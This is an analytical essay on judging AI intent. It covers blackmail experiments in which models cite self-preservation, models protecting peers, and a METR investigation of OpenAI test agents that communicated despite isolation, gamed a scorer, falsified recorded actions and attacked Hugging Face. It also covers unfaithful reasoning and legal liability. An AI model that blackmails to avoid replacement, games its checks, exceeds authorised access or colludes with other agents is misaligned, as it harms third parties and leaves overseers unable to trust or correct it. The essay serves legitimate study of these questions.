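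The models might have been protecting the goal the company had given them. To test this, the researchers removed the assigned goal and told the models that the replacement system would have the same goals as theirs. Most models still resorted to blackmail, so protecting an assigned goal can't be the whole explanation. Blackmail could still save them from being replaced, and some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others didn't believe what the emails said about the new system. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the setup.

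Models may also act to protect other models. In a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026), they did so more often when they had information that other models existed. The researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing a human tendency to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. One could test the second suggestion by replacing the other model with a valuable database. If the models protected the database just as often, an aversion to harming agents would be a poor explanation.

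### Lessons from signing apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of unwanted aims, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They say the ape researchers credited animals with too many human traits, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. They urge people who study scheming to avoid the same errors.

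In a famous anecdote from that period, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". She may have invented a name for swans, or she may have noticed some water and then a bird. To decide between these, we would need to know how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense. Herbert Terrace had raised hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, but he later studied film of their sessions and concluded that Nim often copied what his teachers had just signed.

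A single striking transcript from an AI model is weak evidence that the model schemes. To interpret a transcript in which a model called self-preservation "critical", a reader needs to know how many other transcripts the researchers collected and what the model writes when its survival isn't at stake. Models also learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that resist being switched off, so the model may be repeating a familiar plot. Still, a transcript can show that a behavior is possible, and the lack of good evidence for scheming in one experiment doesn't show that no model schemes.

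### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent's task was to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack.

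The agents' inability to complete their tasks explains only how the attack started, since carrying it out took considerable skill. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and those efforts led to the attack.

The agents don't seem to have misread their instructions either. The instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified flaw, and one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Some doubt remains because agents also received assignments from one another. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated these assignments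 as instructions.

Random variation is unlikely to explain why so many agents did the same thing. Of 533 agents active on their shared message board when the attack began to spread quickly, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. But the agents didn't act independently, because about 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one research model and they were reading one another's messages. A fairer test would give each agent the same opportunity without showing it what the others were doing.

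The remaining possibility is that the agents had an unwanted aim. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly seeking information about how the scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing answers. An AI system classified the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and could give each agent several motives. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

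METR's ranking of the motives is tentative because it didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and it says the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. The evidence that the agents wanted to pass by cheating is much stronger, since that also explains what hundreds of them had been doing for days before the attack. One agent gave up an intermediate goal when it no longer served its aim. It had set up a way to learn about the scorer, but removed it minutes before submitting its work because it estimated that this was more likely to spoil its own task than to help.

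The incident included an accidental version of the test in which an act's expected gain is removed. One leading coordinator treated Hugging Face's systems as a possible way for agents to control the programs they had to break into. When the agents it sent to check found no connection, it seemed to stop pursuing the attack. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of its computing budget. A proper test would give the agents full details of the scorer beforehand and see whether they still attacked. METR couldn't do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

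By their own standard, the agents had also made a mistake. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce passing answers without doing the tasks. They believed the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained improperly, so they didn't rely on these answers. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so they could have passed by submitting them. The agents attacked Hugging Face because of a false belief about what they needed, but they still did it on purpose, as does a burglar who breaks into the wrong house.

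### How far to trust the written reasoning

These conclusions depend heavily on the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. Some of it is convincing because it is incriminating. After noting that the attack was outside the intended scope, one agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents worked hard to hide their actions from the scorer but showed little interest in hiding their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that models may have less reason to hide it because OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning.

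A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it, though. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic put hints in questions and checked whether models mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, but the result shows why a plausible explanation isn't enough to tell a mistake from an intended act.

Agents had also falsified some of their recorded actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined. All the cases it found were obvious, small-scale trials, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. There were over a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one described a plainly deceptive act without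 making clear that it was deceptive.

The agents' actions are a useful check on what they wrote, because the agents behaved much worse than their stated scruples would suggest. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, worried that this would be improper, and asked the others. Another agent objected and the first seems to have dropped the idea, so the ethical concern made a difference in this case. More often, agents wrote that something was wrong and then did it anyway. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

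The investigation also didn't cover how the agents came to behave this way. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The answers would help show whether the agents had a lasting tendency to cheat or were responding to an unusual test.

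### Who is responsible

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law doesn't need to settle what an AI system intended. They hold that current systems don't have intentions as people do. Since many laws impose liability only when someone had a certain intention, companies might escape responsibility by letting AI do the harmful work. Ayres and Balkin would instead judge the system's behaviour by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind it responsible for meeting them. The law could also presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions.

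Their proposal doesn't really depend on the claim that AI has no intentions. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite whether or not the dog meant it, because the owner can control the dog and the dog has no money. The same reasoning would apply to an AI agent that had intentions in the fullest sense.

The presumption about foreseeable consequences is harder to defend as an account of intention. It would imply that the parcel robot intends to scuff the floor, which some formal definitions are meant to avoid. Objective standards can also obscure a difference that matters for prevention. One company's agent may delete files because it has a faulty map of the disk, while another's deletes them to hide that it cheated. Both companies may have been equally careless, but a better map would help only the first company.

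Some laws also explicitly require intention. The main American law against hacking, for example, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. If nobody at a company intended such access, evidence that its AI agents knew they lacked permission doesn't obviously make anyone guilty of the crime. Gervais and Nay would let the law treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without treating the system as a person. Ayres and Balkin could reply that a duty of care would make the company liable more directly, which seems right for civil damages. But people usually reserve punishment for those who knew or should have known what they were doing.

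Recent law has mostly focused on companies and their products. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue negligence and product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death. The same month, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against a radio host. The court considered the company's state of mind rather than ChatGPT's, and one reason for its ruling was the lack of evidence that OpenAI had been negligent or had known the accusation was false.

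A European Union directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was at fault. The directive applies to new products from December 2026. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

California has dealt most directly with companies that blame AI systems for harm. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in a civil case there by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable, so an agent's earlier behaviour may matter in court even if its intentions don't. For example, several researchers told METR that the models behind the Hugging Face attack had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months before the attack.
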